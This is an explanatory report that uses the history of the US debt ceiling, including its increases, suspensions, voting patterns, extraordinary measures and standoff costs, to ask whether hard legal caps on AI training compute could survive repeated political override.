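# Does the US debt ceiling show whether hard caps on AI training compute can survive repeated political override?

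## The debt limit, compute caps and what it means for a cap to survive

The US debt limit, or debt ceiling, is the maximum total debt that federal law allows the government to owe. Congress sets it in dollars. The limit has been $41.1 trillion since July 2025, and by the start of December 2026 the debt was only about $480 billion below it. Congress will almost certainly lift the limit again, because it has raised or suspended it every time the Treasury was about to run out of permission to borrow. It has changed the limit more than 100 times since the Second World War, according to *Debt Ceiling Q&A* (2026), a primer from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a group that advocates smaller deficits.

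Some lawmakers and researchers now want a hard legal cap on the computing power that may go into training or developing the most advanced AI models. One objection is that powerful people would raise the cap as soon as it blocked something enough of them wanted, and the debt limit is the natural example. This report asks whether the history of the debt limit shows that a hard cap on AI training could or could not survive repeated political override. "Override" here means any official act that lets the limited activity exceed the cap. Officials can raise the cap, suspend it, waive it, repeal it or not enforce it.

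### What the debt limit counts

The limit covers nearly all federal debt. Most of it is debt held by the public, meaning Treasury securities owned by investors outside the federal government. The rest is money the government owes to its own accounts, chiefly the trust funds for Social Security, Medicare and federal pensions. When one of these funds takes in more than it pays out, it lends the surplus to the Treasury, and that loan counts towards the limit. In May 2026, according to CRFB, the public held roughly $31 trillion and the government owed its own accounts nearly $8 trillion.

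Because the limit counts both parts, total debt can rise faster than the deficit, which is the gap between what the government spends and what it collects in a year. According to the November 2026 *Financial Audit* by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's own auditor, the deficit for the fiscal year that ended in September was about $2.0 trillion, while total federal debt grew by about $2.5 trillion. As CRFB points out, Congress would have to keep raising the limit even under a balanced budget if the trust funds continued to build up surpluses. The group has suggested limiting debt held by the public instead, or debt as a share of the economy. Although the choice of quantity is open to dispute, the government can measure it. GAO audits the debt figures every year and found them reliable for 2026.

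Congress created the debt limit to make borrowing more flexible, not to restrain it. Before 1917, Congress had to approve each issue of debt in a separate law, which was cumbersome when it had to finance a world war. The Second Liberty Bond Act of 1917 let the Treasury borrow up to $11.5 billion and gave it more freedom over how to do so. The Congressional Research Service's *The Debt Limit* (2015) explains that the act combined an overall limit with separate limits on particular kinds of debt, unlike the single limit used today. Congress loosened those restrictions through the 1920s and 1930s, and in 1939 it created a single limit of $45 billion on nearly all federal debt.

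In 1939 the government owed $40.4 billion, so the new limit left a margin of about 10%. The margin was much larger in 1919, when the limit was $43 billion and actual debt was $25.5 billion, according to an account on the History News Network. Congress most recently raised the limit in July 2025, to $41.1 trillion. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Debt and the Debt Limit in 2025* puts total debt two months later at $37.4 trillion, so the margin was again about 10%. By late November 2026 it was down to 1.2%.

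### How long the remaining room will last

Debt subject to the limit stood at $40.62 trillion on 27 November 2026 and at $40.38 trillion a month earlier, as Pringle reported in *Congress now has 10 days to avoid the fourth shutdown* (2026). That is an increase of $240 billion, or about $8 billion a day. The simple sum is then:

$41.1 trillion − $40.62 trillion = $480 billion of room

$480 billion ÷ $8 billion a day = 60 days

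Sixty days from 27 November is 26 January 2027. But the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank that publishes regular forecasts of the debt limit, expects the government to reach it in February or March, because large tax refunds usually cause large deficits in those months (Rainey, 2026, *US Will Hit Debt Limit Again in Early 2027*).

The weak point in the sixty-day calculation is its assumption that the government borrows at a steady pace. Federal borrowing is uneven, even within the month behind the $8 billion figure. In early November, Bank of America analysts put the remaining room at $557 billion, according to *The U.S. will hit its debt limit sooner than expected* (Ma, 2026). Combined with the other two readings, this means the government used about $160 billion of room in the last days of October and first days of November, then only about $77 billion over roughly the next three weeks.

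The winter months differ just as much. The deficit was $145 billion in December 2025, according to the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO's) *Monthly Budget Review* (2026) for January. CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026) for February puts it at $95 billion in January 2026 and $308 billion in February. Companies make tax payments in mid-December, and the Treasury plans around them. In a 2025 statement quoted by the financial news service MNI (2025), the Treasury said it expected to trim its sales of short-term debt in December and increase them again from mid-January. Most tax refunds go out between February and May.

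The Treasury's own plans for this winter are consistent with the Center's figure of two months. It expected to borrow $618 billion from private investors between October and December 2026 and another $800 billion between January and March, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Expects $618 Billion in Fourth-Quarter Borrowing* (2026). Debt subject to the limit passed $40 trillion on 1 October, so adding $618 billion gives about $40.62 trillion at the end of December. The debt had already reached that level on 27 November, so on these plans December would use almost none of the room under the limit. From January the Treasury would borrow nearly $9 billion a day, and the remaining $480 billion would last until late February. About $150 billion of the planned borrowing would only build up the Treasury's cash balance, and without it the room would last until about 8 March. This arithmetic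 is rough, partly because it leaves out the trust funds.

*Projecting the Debt Limit*, from the National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group, gives a different forecast, in which the debt is most likely to reach the limit in May 2027 but could do so anytime from February to July. A later date is quite possible because April brings in a lot of tax, so a debt just under the limit in March could stay there for some weeks. Once the debt reaches the limit, the Treasury can keep paying bills for some months through accounting steps known as extraordinary measures, until the "X date", when it can no longer pay them all on time.

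### Training compute, caps and thresholds

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP per second the car's speed.

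According to the same article, early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could barely add or multiply, and the skill seemed to appear suddenly in models trained with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A chip performing 10^15 operations per second without a pause would need about 230 days to do that many. A thousand such chips would need less than six hours, but the training compute would be the same.

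Compute appeals to policymakers because developers can estimate it before training starts, others can verify it afterwards, and more of it has generally produced more capable models. But there is less agreement on how to count compute than on how to count federal debt. Most estimates include only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of data, and leave out test runs and later refinements. The European Union's AI Act counts more, including later refinements and the generation of synthetic training data. Two laws could therefore set the same cap in FLOP but allow different amounts of computation.

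Training compute has also grown much faster than the debt. Federal debt took ten years to double, from $19.6 trillion in 2016 to $40.2 trillion in 2026. The compute used to train notable AI models grew four- to fivefold each year between 2010 and May 2024, according to research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. A legislature that wanted to stop growth would leave no margin above the largest training run of the day, but one that wanted to allow some growth might have set the limit 10% above it, the same margin as the 1939 debt limit. On that trend, developers would have reached the limit in three or four weeks. At last year's growth rate, the federal debt takes about a year and a half to use up the same margin.

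People often confuse compute caps with compute thresholds. A *compute cap* forbids using more than a stated amount or share of computing power. A *compute threshold* is an amount above which duties such as reporting or testing begin, while training stays legal. If a company plans a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would require it to file reports and do tests but let it train the model, whereas a cap at the same level would forbid the run.

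*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends a threshold, which is milder than a cap, and would use compute as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, contained a threshold, and so does the EU's AI Act. The debt limit, however, is a cap. The history of thresholds is only indirect evidence about compute caps, because raising a threshold saves a company some work, while raising a cap allows it to build something that was previously illegal.

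The debt limit also differs from a compute cap in that it applies to a running total of all federal borrowing, which seldom falls for long. A cap on training compute would normally apply to each model separately, so a company could keep training new models below the cap indefinitely without asking anyone to change it.

### Three tests of survival

People who say that a cap "survived" or "failed" may mean different things. It helps to ask three questions about any cap.

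One test of whether a cap survives is whether its number stays the same. The debt limit plainly fails this test, because it is now about 900 times the $45 billion set in 1939. Inflation and a larger economy account for part of the rise, and a fixed dollar limit would have become stricter with every decade.

*Does the rule stay in law?* The debt limit has done well here, lasting in one form or another since 1917. Suspensions are harder to classify. No limit applied from June 2023 until January 2025, but the act that suspended it also set the date of its return, so the rule was dormant rather than repealed. It may not last. President Trump wants to scrap the limit, and *How Democrats Could Work With Trump to Eliminate the Debt Ceiling* (Popli, 2026) reported that Representative Brendan Boyle, a Democrat, saw a chance to do so with Trump if Democrats won the House. Democrats have since won both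 chambers.

*Does the rule still change behaviour?* This question is the hardest to answer because it requires guessing what would have happened without the rule. The answer also depends on whose behaviour one means. NTU's *How Congress Should Respond to the Debt Limit* concedes that the limit does not determine how much the government spends or owes, but defends it because it makes lawmakers periodically review the policies behind the debt. That would be a real effect on Congress, but a much weaker one than the word "ceiling" suggests. For a compute cap, what matters most is whether developers train smaller models, or train them later, than they would have without it.

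A cap can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. If a legislature capped training runs and then gave in to pressure every year, raising the cap by half each time, the cap would be about 3.4 times its original level after three years. Critics would be right to say it had never held. But if the largest runs would otherwise have grown fourfold a year, they would have become 64 times as big, so a cap that developers obeyed would still have restrained them a great deal. A cap could also stay in force, unchanged, for a decade and do very little, because developers learned to get the same abilities from fewer operations or moved the work into stages the rule did not count. A tally of increases therefore cannot by itself show whether a limit restrained anything.

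The debt limit also cannot settle the question alone. The more than 100 changes to it are closer to one repeated case than to a large sample, because they all come from one legislature and concern one kind of activity. The case is not randomly chosen, since people know the debt limit because Congress changes it in public, against a deadline and amid loud argument, and limits that everybody quietly obeys get much less attention. The case can show that a legislature may keep a hard number in law for generations and move it whenever it is about to stop something. How often this happens to hard numbers in general, and whether AI training is enough like government borrowing for it to happen there, depend on why Congress has moved this one.

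## How Congress raises, suspends and resets the debt limit

The debt limit is a dollar figure in one subsection of federal law, and Congress changes it much as it changes any other law. Both chambers pass a bill that replaces the old figure, and the President signs it. The House needs only a simple majority. In the Senate, a minority can filibuster, or prolong debate indefinitely, unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. Neither party has held 60 seats for a full year since the 1970s, so an ordinary increase usually needs votes from both parties.

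Few members like voting to raise the debt limit, because the vote is easy to attack in a campaign. Voting no carries little risk as long as enough colleagues vote yes. Over the past half-century, Congress has therefore devised several ways to lift the limit with fewer members openly voting for a larger number, which left the cap in law but made it easier to override.

### Increases on their own and inside larger bills

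The simplest way for Congress to raise the debt limit is to pass a bill that does nothing else. *Legislative Procedures for Adjusting the Public Debt Limit* (Heniff, 2016) describes the usual path for such a bill, which comes from the House Ways and Means Committee or the Senate Finance Committee. The House normally votes under a special rule that restricts debate and amendments. The Senate has no such restrictions, so senators can talk at length and try to attach unrelated proposals.

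When a bill only raises the debt limit, members can't justify their vote by pointing to something else in it. In June 2002 the House voted 215 to 214 for such a bill, which raised the limit by $450 billion, to $6.4 trillion. In May 2011 it voted 318 to 97 against another, which would have raised the limit by $2.4 trillion. Nine weeks later it passed a law that allowed an increase of up to $2.4 trillion but also cut spending.

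Leaders often put a debt limit increase inside a bill that members want for other reasons. In early 2009 the House passed President Obama's economic stimulus without changing the debt limit. The Senate added an increase to its version, negotiators kept it, and the final law raised the limit by $789 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Votes on Measures to Adjust the Statutory Debt Limit, 1978 to Present* (2025) lists 63 laws that changed or suspended the limit. By a count of those lists, 29 dealt with the limit alone and 34 were larger bills. Since the start of 2011, larger bills have outnumbered the others nine to three.

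Debt-limit changes have also passed more comfortably as part of larger bills. None of the three stand-alone laws since 2011 got more than 221 votes in the House or 55 in the Senate. The eight larger bills passed under ordinary procedures all got at least 240 votes in the House and 63 in the Senate. Being part of a larger bill probably explains only part of the difference, because leaders tend to turn to a stand-alone increase when talks on a broader deal have failed.

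Congress can also keep the limit at the same amount but change which debt counts toward it. In February 1996, after a budget dispute blocked an increase, the House voted 396 to 0 to exempt new borrowing equal to one month of Social Security benefits. The limit stayed at $4.9 trillion until the end of March, but the Treasury could legally owe more.

### The Gephardt rule

In 1979 the House adopted a rule that let it pass a debt limit increase without a separate vote. The rule, proposed by Richard Gephardt, a Democratic representative from Missouri, tied the limit to the budget resolution, Congress's yearly plan for spending and revenue. That plan already had to state the level of debt it implied, but it does not become law, so it could not change the limit itself. Under the rule, once both chambers had adopted the plan, the House clerk drew up a separate resolution that changed the limit to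 match. The House treated its vote on the budget as a vote for that resolution too, and sent the resolution to the Senate.

Gephardt argued that members should settle the debt level when they vote for the spending that creates the debt. His critics replied that the rule let members avoid a vote for which the public should hold them accountable. Both descriptions of the rule were accurate, and which view prevailed has often depended on which party controlled the House. The House dropped the rule in 2001 and restored it in 2003. Republicans repealed it when they took over the House in 2011, Democrats revived it in 2019, and Republicans repealed it again in January 2023.

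The rule achieved less than either side's arguments implied. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Debt Limit Legislation* (2023), it produced 20 resolutions, of which 15 became law, and the House never voted directly on ten of those 15. Congress changed the limit 57 times between 1980 and 2022, so the rule spared House members a separate vote less than a fifth of the time. It had no effect in years when Congress failed to agree on a budget. It also did not bind the Senate, which could debate and amend the resolution like any other measure. In 1985 senators attached a system of deficit targets to one of these resolutions, and the House then had to vote on it. Under the version revived in 2019, the House could send the Senate a resolution suspending the limit by adopting a budget on its own, but it never sent one that way.

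### Letting the President raise it

The Budget Control Act, which ended the standoff of summer 2011, let the debt limit rise unless Congress acted to stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Debt Limit Since 2011* (2022) describes the steps.

On 2 August 2011 President Obama signed the act and certified that the debt was within $100 billion of the limit. The limit rose by $400 billion at once. Fifty days after the certification, it would rise by another $500 billion unless Congress enacted a resolution of disapproval. Once the debt was again within $100 billion of the limit, the President could issue a second certification. If Congress did not disapprove within 15 days, the limit would rise by a further $1.2 trillion.

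An ordinary increase in the debt limit needs a majority of the House and usually 60 senators. Under the 2011 procedure, Congress could block an increase by passing a resolution of disapproval. The resolution needed only a simple majority in each chamber, but the President could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both. A President who wanted to borrow more could therefore secure the increase with the support of only 34 senators or 146 representatives.

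The procedure also let members vote against an increase knowing it would happen anyway. The House voted 232 to 186 to disapprove the $500 billion increase and 239 to 176 to disapprove the $1.2 trillion increase. The Senate declined to go along either time, and the limit rose on schedule. Congress used a similar procedure once more, in October 2013, to suspend the limit. The House passed the suspension 285 to 144, then voted 222 to 191 to disapprove it two weeks later. The Senate again refused to take up the disapproval measure, so the suspension stood.

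### Suspensions, and how the number comes back

Most of the growth in the limit since 2011 has come from suspensions, which Congress first used in February 2013. A suspension lifts the debt limit until a set date, and suspensions have lasted from three months to two years. Because the law contains no dollar amount, members don't have to vote for a figure in the trillions. Congress also doesn't have to deal with the limit again while the suspension lasts.

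The most recent one shows how the number returns. In December 2021 Congress set the limit at $31,381 billion. The debt reached it in January 2023, and the Treasury got by on extraordinary measures until 3 June, when President Biden signed the Fiscal Responsibility Act. That law suspended the limit through 1 January 2025. For those 19 months the government borrowed whatever its spending and tax laws required. On 2 January 2025 the limit came back into force at $36,104 billion, which the Congressional Research Service describes as "the precise level" of the debt it covered on that day. So:

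$36,104 billion − $31,381 billion = $4,723 billion added to the limit

$36,104 billion limit − $36,104 billion of debt = no room to borrow

The suspension would have raised the limit to cover whatever the government borrowed while it was in force. If the debt had grown by $2 trillion, the limit would have returned at about $33.4 trillion, and if it had grown by $8 trillion, at about $39.4 trillion. In an ordinary increase, Congress chooses the new limit before the debt rises towards it, whereas after a suspension the Treasury calculates the new limit from what has already been borrowed. If lawmakers suspended and reset a compute cap in the same way, it would return at the amount of compute used in the largest training run during the suspension.

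A suspension leaves a few constraints in place. The Treasury is not supposed to use one to stockpile cash for later, or at least some members who voted for the first suspension intended that. The Treasury had $60 billion in cash when that suspension became law and $34 billion on the first working day after it ended, when the debt was just $25 million below the new limit. The Treasury did not publicly explain how it had calculated that limit.

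The end date matters more because the limit returns with no room for further borrowing. The Treasury normally has to start extraordinary measures within days, and Congress faces a new deadline some months later. A suspension therefore lifts the limit on borrowing but still sets the timing of the next dispute. In January 2025, a trust fund linked to Medicare was about to redeem some of its Treasury securities, which lowered the debt slightly and delayed the start of the measures until 21 January.

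### Raising it with 51 votes

In 2021 Democrats held the White House, the House and half the Senate, where the Vice President could break ties. The two-year suspension that President Trump signed in 2019 ended that summer. Republican senators refused to help renew it, and their leader, Mitch McConnell, told Democrats to raise the limit alone through budget reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority.

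In October the Republicans let a stand-alone increase of $480 billion come to a vote, and it passed the Senate 50 to 48 on party lines. Four days after President Biden signed it, the Treasury told Congress that the debt had reached the limit again. McConnell and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, then agreed on a two-step solution, according to *Debt Ceiling Talks Go Down to the Wire — Again* (2023), FactCheck.org's history of recent standoffs. Congress first passed a law that exempted a single debt limit increase from the filibuster. With 50 seats, Democrats needed some Republicans to let that law through the Senate. The $2.5 trillion increase then passed 50 to 49 without a Republican vote. Senator Ted Cruz called the arrangement a "terrible deal" that made his party complicit. Senators could still filibuster any later increase.

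Congress can also raise the debt limit through budget reconciliation, a permanent procedure it created in 1974 to help carry out its yearly budget plans. Both chambers first adopt a budget resolution that instructs committees to write changes to taxes, spending or the debt limit. The Senate then considers the resulting bill under a fixed limit on debate, so a minority cannot filibuster it. Amendments must be relevant, and the bill may not contain matters unrelated to the budget. CRFB notes that a reconciliation bill can raise the debt limit only by a stated dollar amount and cannot suspend it, so a party that wants to act alone must specify the size of the increase.

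Congress used reconciliation to raise the debt limit in 1986, 1990, 1993 and 1997, but not again until 2025. In between, the Senate adopted a rule that forbade doing so in bills under the 2016 budget plan. In May 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that the government would probably be unable to pay all its bills on time from August, according to Brookings' *What is the federal debt ceiling?* (2017, since updated). Republicans used reconciliation to pass a $5 trillion increase in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, their main tax and spending law. The Senate passed the bill 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, and the House passed it 218 to 214. No Democrat in either chamber voted for it. President Trump signed it on 4 July.

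This was the largest increase Congress has ever made by a set dollar amount, twice the previous record from December 2021. It was still smaller than the $6.4 trillion added by the 2019 suspension, which set no dollar amount. CRFB expects the same law to add $4.1 trillion to the debt, which would use up most of the increase.

### Every change since 2011

The table lists all twelve laws since 2011, with the votes on final passage. For suspensions, it gives the limit that applied when the suspension ended. The figures come from the Congressional Research Service, including its *Debt Limit Suspensions* (2025), and the increases are calculated from them by subtraction.

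| Signed | What the law did | Limit afterwards ($ billion) | Increase ($ billion) | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2011 | Increase in three steps, two open to disapproval | 16,394 | 2,100 | 269–161 | 74–26 |
| Feb 2013 | Suspension to May 2013 | 16,699 | 305 | 285–144 | 64–34 |
| Oct 2013 | Suspension to Feb 2014, open to disapproval | 17,212 | 513 | 285–144 | 81–18 |
| Feb 2014 | Suspension to Mar 2015 | 18,113 | 901 | 221–201 | 55–43 |
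| Nov 2015 | Suspension to Mar 2017 | 19,809 | 1,696 | 266–167 | 64–35 |
| Sept 2017 | Suspension to Dec 2017 | 20,456 | 647 | 316–90 | 80–17 |
| Feb 2018 | Suspension to Mar 2019 | 21,988 | 1,532 | 240–186 | 71–28 |
| Aug 2019 | Suspension to July 2021 | 28,401 | 6,413 | 284–149 | 67–28 |
| Oct 2021 | Stand-alone increase | 28,881 | 480 | 219–212 | 50–48 |
| Dec 2021 | Increase under the one-time Senate procedure | 31,381 | 2,500 | 221–209 | 50–49 |
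| June 2023 | Suspension to Jan 2025 | 36,104 | 4,723 | 314–117 | 63–36 |
| July 2025 | Increase through reconciliation | 41,104 | 5,000 | 218–214 | 51–50 |

The limit rose by $26.8 trillion over this period. The eight suspensions account for $16.7 trillion (62%) of that increase, so Congress never voted on a figure for most of it.

### How many times Congress has changed it

Journalists often write that Congress has acted on the debt limit 78 times since 1960. The number comes from a U.S. Treasury fact sheet, *Debt Limit Myth v Fact* (May 2011), which counted every law that raised the limit, extended a temporary increase or redefined what the limit covers. Of these, 49 were passed under Republican presidents and 29 under Democratic ones. The U.S. Treasury's *Debt Limit* page still carried the same figures in 2026, although Congress had passed all twelve laws in the table after the 2011 count.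 Those laws bring the total since 1960 to 90, with 53 under Republican presidents and 37 under Democratic ones.

Other counts are higher mainly because they start earlier. Heniff (2011) counted 91 laws since 1940 in an earlier edition of *Legislative Procedures for Adjusting the Public Debt Limit*, published in the same month as the Treasury's fact sheet. GovInfo's *Statutory Limits on Federal Debt* (2008) lists 13 statutes from 1940 to 1959, which is exactly the difference between his count and the Treasury's. Adding the twelve later laws to Heniff's 91 gives 103 since 1940.

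The figure of more than 100 changes since the Second World War is harder to reproduce. The Congressional Research Service put it at 104 in December 2025, and Congress has not changed the limit since. But six of the 103 laws date from before the end of the war, leaving 97. Both counts include 22 changes since 2001, so the gap of seven must come from earlier decades. The Service does not list the acts behind its total, so the evidence supports nothing more precise than "about 100 since the war".

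The exact number of acts matters less than how much they differ. Seven of the laws date from a single dispute in 1990, when Congress kept the government going with short extensions while it negotiated a budget. One of them, signed on 25 October, lasted two days and left the limit unchanged. The 2019 suspension also counts as one act. A few early changes lowered the limit. Congress now changes the limit about half as often as it used to, with 22 laws since 2001 against 41 between 1978 and 2000, largely because each law lasts longer. The fall in overrides is therefore a sign that the cap has weakened.

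### Who votes for increases

Since 1978, the House has passed six debt limit increases by four votes or fewer, and in 1986 the Senate passed one by 36 to 35. The list of votes covers only bills that became law, so it doesn't show how often leaders tried and failed first.

The best predictor of a member's vote is whether the President belongs to the same party. In February 2014, under Obama, a suspension with no conditions passed the Senate without any Republican votes, and 199 House Republicans opposed it. In 2021, under Biden, no Republican senator voted for either increase. In 2025, under Trump, Republicans cast every vote for an increase twice as large as the one they had all opposed in December 2021.

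Democrats have changed sides too. Every Senate Democrat who voted in March 2006 opposed an increase that President George W. Bush wanted, which passed 52 to 48. One was Barack Obama, who later signed eight increases and suspensions as President. Senate Democrats almost unanimously backed the ones from his second term, but none supported the 2025 increase.

The habit seems to be old. In September 1979, under President Carter, the House passed an increase by 219 votes to 198. In February 1981, a few weeks after Ronald Reagan took office, it passed another by 305 to 104. Democrats then had 243 seats, so at least 62 Republicans must have voted for Reagan's increase. The totals do not show which members switched, and the two bills were not identical.

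Party loyalty doesn't explain all of the votes. Democrats helped Trump suspend the limit in September 2017, when all 17 senators who voted no were Republicans. They helped again in 2019, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had made higher spending caps her condition. Republicans voted for the 2011 increase under Obama, and many voted for the 2023 suspension under Biden, when the bills included spending restraints they had demanded. An opposition party will vote for an increase if it helped write the bill, and otherwise leaves the job to the President's party. Some conservative Republicans vote no under presidents of either party, which is one reason Republican leaders have so often needed Democratic votes.

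A vote against an increase is poor evidence that a member wants the limit to hold. In 2014 and October 2021, the Senate passed debt limit bills with fewer than 60 votes and none from Republicans. Republicans could have blocked either bill with a filibuster, but enough of them allowed a final vote, in which they then voted against the bill.

Democrats will control both chambers when the new Congress meets in January 2027, but Trump will hold the veto. Unless Republicans raise the limit before then, neither party will be able to pass the next increase alone. Past increases suggest that Democrats will supply votes if they get something in return.

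## What happens when the debt limit is reached and not raised

When the debt reaches the limit, the Treasury keeps paying every bill, usually for months, while Congress argues. It can still replace maturing securities with new ones, collect taxes, and draw on the cash in its account at the Federal Reserve. GAO calls such a period an impasse. It counted 13 between 2011 and 2025, all of which ended with an increase or a suspension of the limit.

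The Bipartisan Policy Center expects the next impasse to begin in February or March 2027. It expects the Treasury to keep paying its bills for another six to nine months after that, and thinks October is the most likely month for the X date, as Rainey reported.

### Making room under the limit

The debt limit also covers what the government owes to its own accounts. Most extraordinary measures temporarily reduce that debt so that the Treasury can borrow the same amount from the public without exceeding the limit.

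The Treasury's largest source of extra room to borrow under the limit is the G Fund, a retirement savings fund for federal employees. The fund holds Treasury securities that mature after one day, and the Treasury normally reissues them daily. During an impasse, it can leave some of the money uninvested. If it leaves $10 billion uninvested, the recorded debt falls to $10 billion below the limit, and the Treasury can sell $10 billion of new securities to investors and spend the proceeds. The recorded debt is then back at the limit, but the government still has to return $10 billion to the fund, so in economic terms it has lawfully gone past the limit. The Treasury first used such measures in 1985, and in 1986 and 1987 Congress authorised it to use the G Fund and the main civil service pension fund in this way.

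The Congressional Research Service's *Debt Limit Policy Questions* (2025) lists how much room the Treasury expected from each measure in 2025.

| Account or security | What the Treasury does | Room created |
|---|---|---|
| G Fund | Leaves the fund's money uninvested | $298 billion |
| Civil service pension fund and postal retirees' health fund | Suspends new investments and redeems some pension fund securities early | $145 billion at the end of June, plus $8.8 billion a month |
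| Exchange Stabilization Fund, which helps steady exchange rates | Leaves the fund's dollars uninvested | $20 billion |
| Federal Financing Bank, a government lender | Swaps debt that doesn't count towards the limit for debt that does | $0.3 billion |
| Special securities for state and local governments | Stops selling them | None, but it prevents about $10 billion of new debt a month |

Once the limit rises, the law requires the Treasury to reinvest the money it held out of the retirement and postal funds and to make up the interest they missed. After the 2011 impasse, it put back $239.9 billion, including $137.5 billion for the G Fund, and paid $916.9 million in lost interest, according to GAO's 2012 audit. The Exchange Stabilization Fund got its principal back but lost $55,630 in interest, because no law lets the Treasury restore that fund's interest.

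The audit also shows how carefully the Treasury tracks the debt. In late 2011 a programming error understated the debt, then about $15 trillion, by $181 million. The Treasury found the mistake, and auditors confirmed that it could have held back enough from the Exchange Stabilization Fund to cover the difference. The Treasury then took back $402.63 in interest it had overpaid to the fund. The officials who administer this cap comply with it closely, and Congress overrides it.

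### How the cash runs out

Extraordinary measures alone would not carry the government from March to October. The one-off amounts in the table add up to about $463 billion, and last year's deficit averaged $167 billion a month. Most of the extra time comes from cash. The Treasury has held about $800 billion on average outside impasses in recent years, so a rough sum is:

$463 billion of measures + $800 billion of cash = $1,263 billion

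$1,263 billion ÷ $167 billion a month = 7.6 months

That is in the middle of the Center's range. The calculation uses the 2025 amounts, ignores seasonal variation, and assumes the Treasury would spend its last dollar. The Treasury came fairly close to doing so in 2023. According to GAO, its account held $378 billion on 18 January, the day before that impasse began, and $87 billion on 12 April. Tax payments lifted the balance to $265 billion within a week. By 31 May only $49 billion was left, about a third of the $150 billion the Treasury treats as its minimum. President Biden signed the suspension three days later.

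Forecasts of the X date change because they depend heavily on when taxes arrive. In April 2011 the Treasury expected to run out of room to borrow in early July, and a month later it changed the date to 2 August. Ma reports that Bank of America's analysts expect an X date in November 2027 but see a risk that the Treasury will come close to running out of money that August, when Congress is usually in recess. NTU's forecast is February 2028.

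After the X date, the Treasury could spend only what it took in. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government spent about $408 billion in an average October over the past decade, $134 billion more than it took in. Without borrowing, it would have left about a third of its bills unpaid.

Nobody knows for certain which bills would go unpaid. The government makes more than 80 million payments a month, and Treasury officials have called it unrealistic to pick out the important ones. According to a 2012 report by the Treasury's inspector general, cited by CRFB, the least harmful option officials considered in 2011 was to delay all payments until there was enough money to cover a full day's worth. If receipts covered two-thirds of the bills, each day's payments would take a day and a half to fund. After 20 working days the Treasury would have paid about 13 days' bills, and the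 delay would keep growing. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation, which campaigns for lower federal debt, thinks the Treasury would probably have kept paying bondholders on time. Whether missing only other payments would count as a default depends on the definition, since GAO uses the word only for missed payments on Treasury securities and CRFB uses it for any unpaid obligation.

People have proposed ways around the X date, such as minting a coin with a very high face value or declaring the limit unconstitutional, but CRFB doubts that any of them is available.

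### Why the limit binds so late

By the time the debt reaches the limit, Congress has already made the decisions that produced it. Tax laws determine roughly how much money comes in, and spending laws determine how much must go out. Borrowing is what remains:

borrowing = spending required by law − revenue raised by law

The debt limit forbids further borrowing but does not change spending or taxes. At the X date, the Treasury would therefore be legally required to pay what Congress has ordered, collect only the taxes Congress has set, and borrow no more, but it could not do all three at once.

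A member of Congress who dislikes the 2025 tax cuts cannot undo them by voting against a debt-limit increase in 2027. The vote would only affect whether the government can pay soldiers, pensioners and contractors what it already owes them. The Congressional Research Service's *Reaching the Debt Limit* concludes that debt-limit bills give Congress little short-term control over the budget, because earlier laws create the need to raise the limit. In theory, Congress could cut spending or raise taxes enough to stop borrowing. CRFB considers that unachievable in the near term, which seems right given a deficit of $2 trillion.

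The debt limit restricts the borrowing needed to pay for spending that Congress has already committed to. Supporters hope that the prospect of reaching the limit will make Congress commit to less, but once the government owes the money, enforcing the limit only harms the people waiting to be paid.

### What standoffs have cost

Standoffs raise the Treasury's borrowing costs even when Congress ends them in time, because investors who fear a late payment demand a higher return. The size of this effect is uncertain, and the best-known estimate is probably the least reliable.

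That estimate is GAO's $1.3 billion for 2011. For its 2012 report, GAO measured the gap between the returns on private securities and those on Treasury securities of similar length from 6 January to 1 August 2011, and compared it with the gap in the previous three months. A narrower gap meant that investors saw less difference in risk between the government and private borrowers. After adjusting for the stock market, economic activity and the Federal Reserve's purchases, GAO found that the gap had narrowed by 0.11 to 0.33 percentage points for securities lasting two years or more. It applied these changes to everything the Treasury sold in the period. The result covers only fiscal year 2011, although many of those securities stayed in circulation for years.

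GAO found almost no change for securities lasting a year or less, which is odd because a default in August 2011 would have threatened those about to mature. GAO also acknowledged that many other things can move interest rates over seven months.

For the 2013 impasse, GAO used a more precise method. It measured concern about the debt limit by counting daily Google searches and Bloomberg news articles on the subject, and estimated how much Treasury rates rose as concern increased. It then applied these estimates to each auction. The extra cost through September 2014 was between $38 million and a little over $70 million, depending on the version of the model.

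In March 2026 GAO published estimates of the extra interest from eight impasses. Two Treasury bills that mature a few days apart should normally offer almost the same return. When investors demand a higher return on the bill that matures just after the expected X date, they are worried about default. GAO defined the period of acute concern as running from when that gap appeared until Congress acted. It estimated how far rates in that period departed from those predicted from unaffected securities, and counted the extra interest over the following year.

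| Impasse | Days of acute concern | Extra interest in the first year ($ million, 2024 prices) |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 27 | 26 to 27 |
| 2013 | 23 | 23 to 30 |
| 2015 | 19 | 6 to 8 |
| 2017 | 93 | 2 to 3 |
| 2018 | 37 | 6 to 7 |
| 2021 (two combined) | 122 | −2 to 0 |
| 2023 | 59 | 43 to 89 |

The total is $107 million to $161 million. The new figure for 2011 is about a fiftieth of the old estimate of $1.3 billion. GAO warns that the two are not directly comparable, but says the newer method lets it attribute costs to the impasse with more confidence. CRFB and the Peterson Foundation still quote the $1.3 billion, which is best read as a rough estimate that may include substantial costs unrelated to the debt limit.

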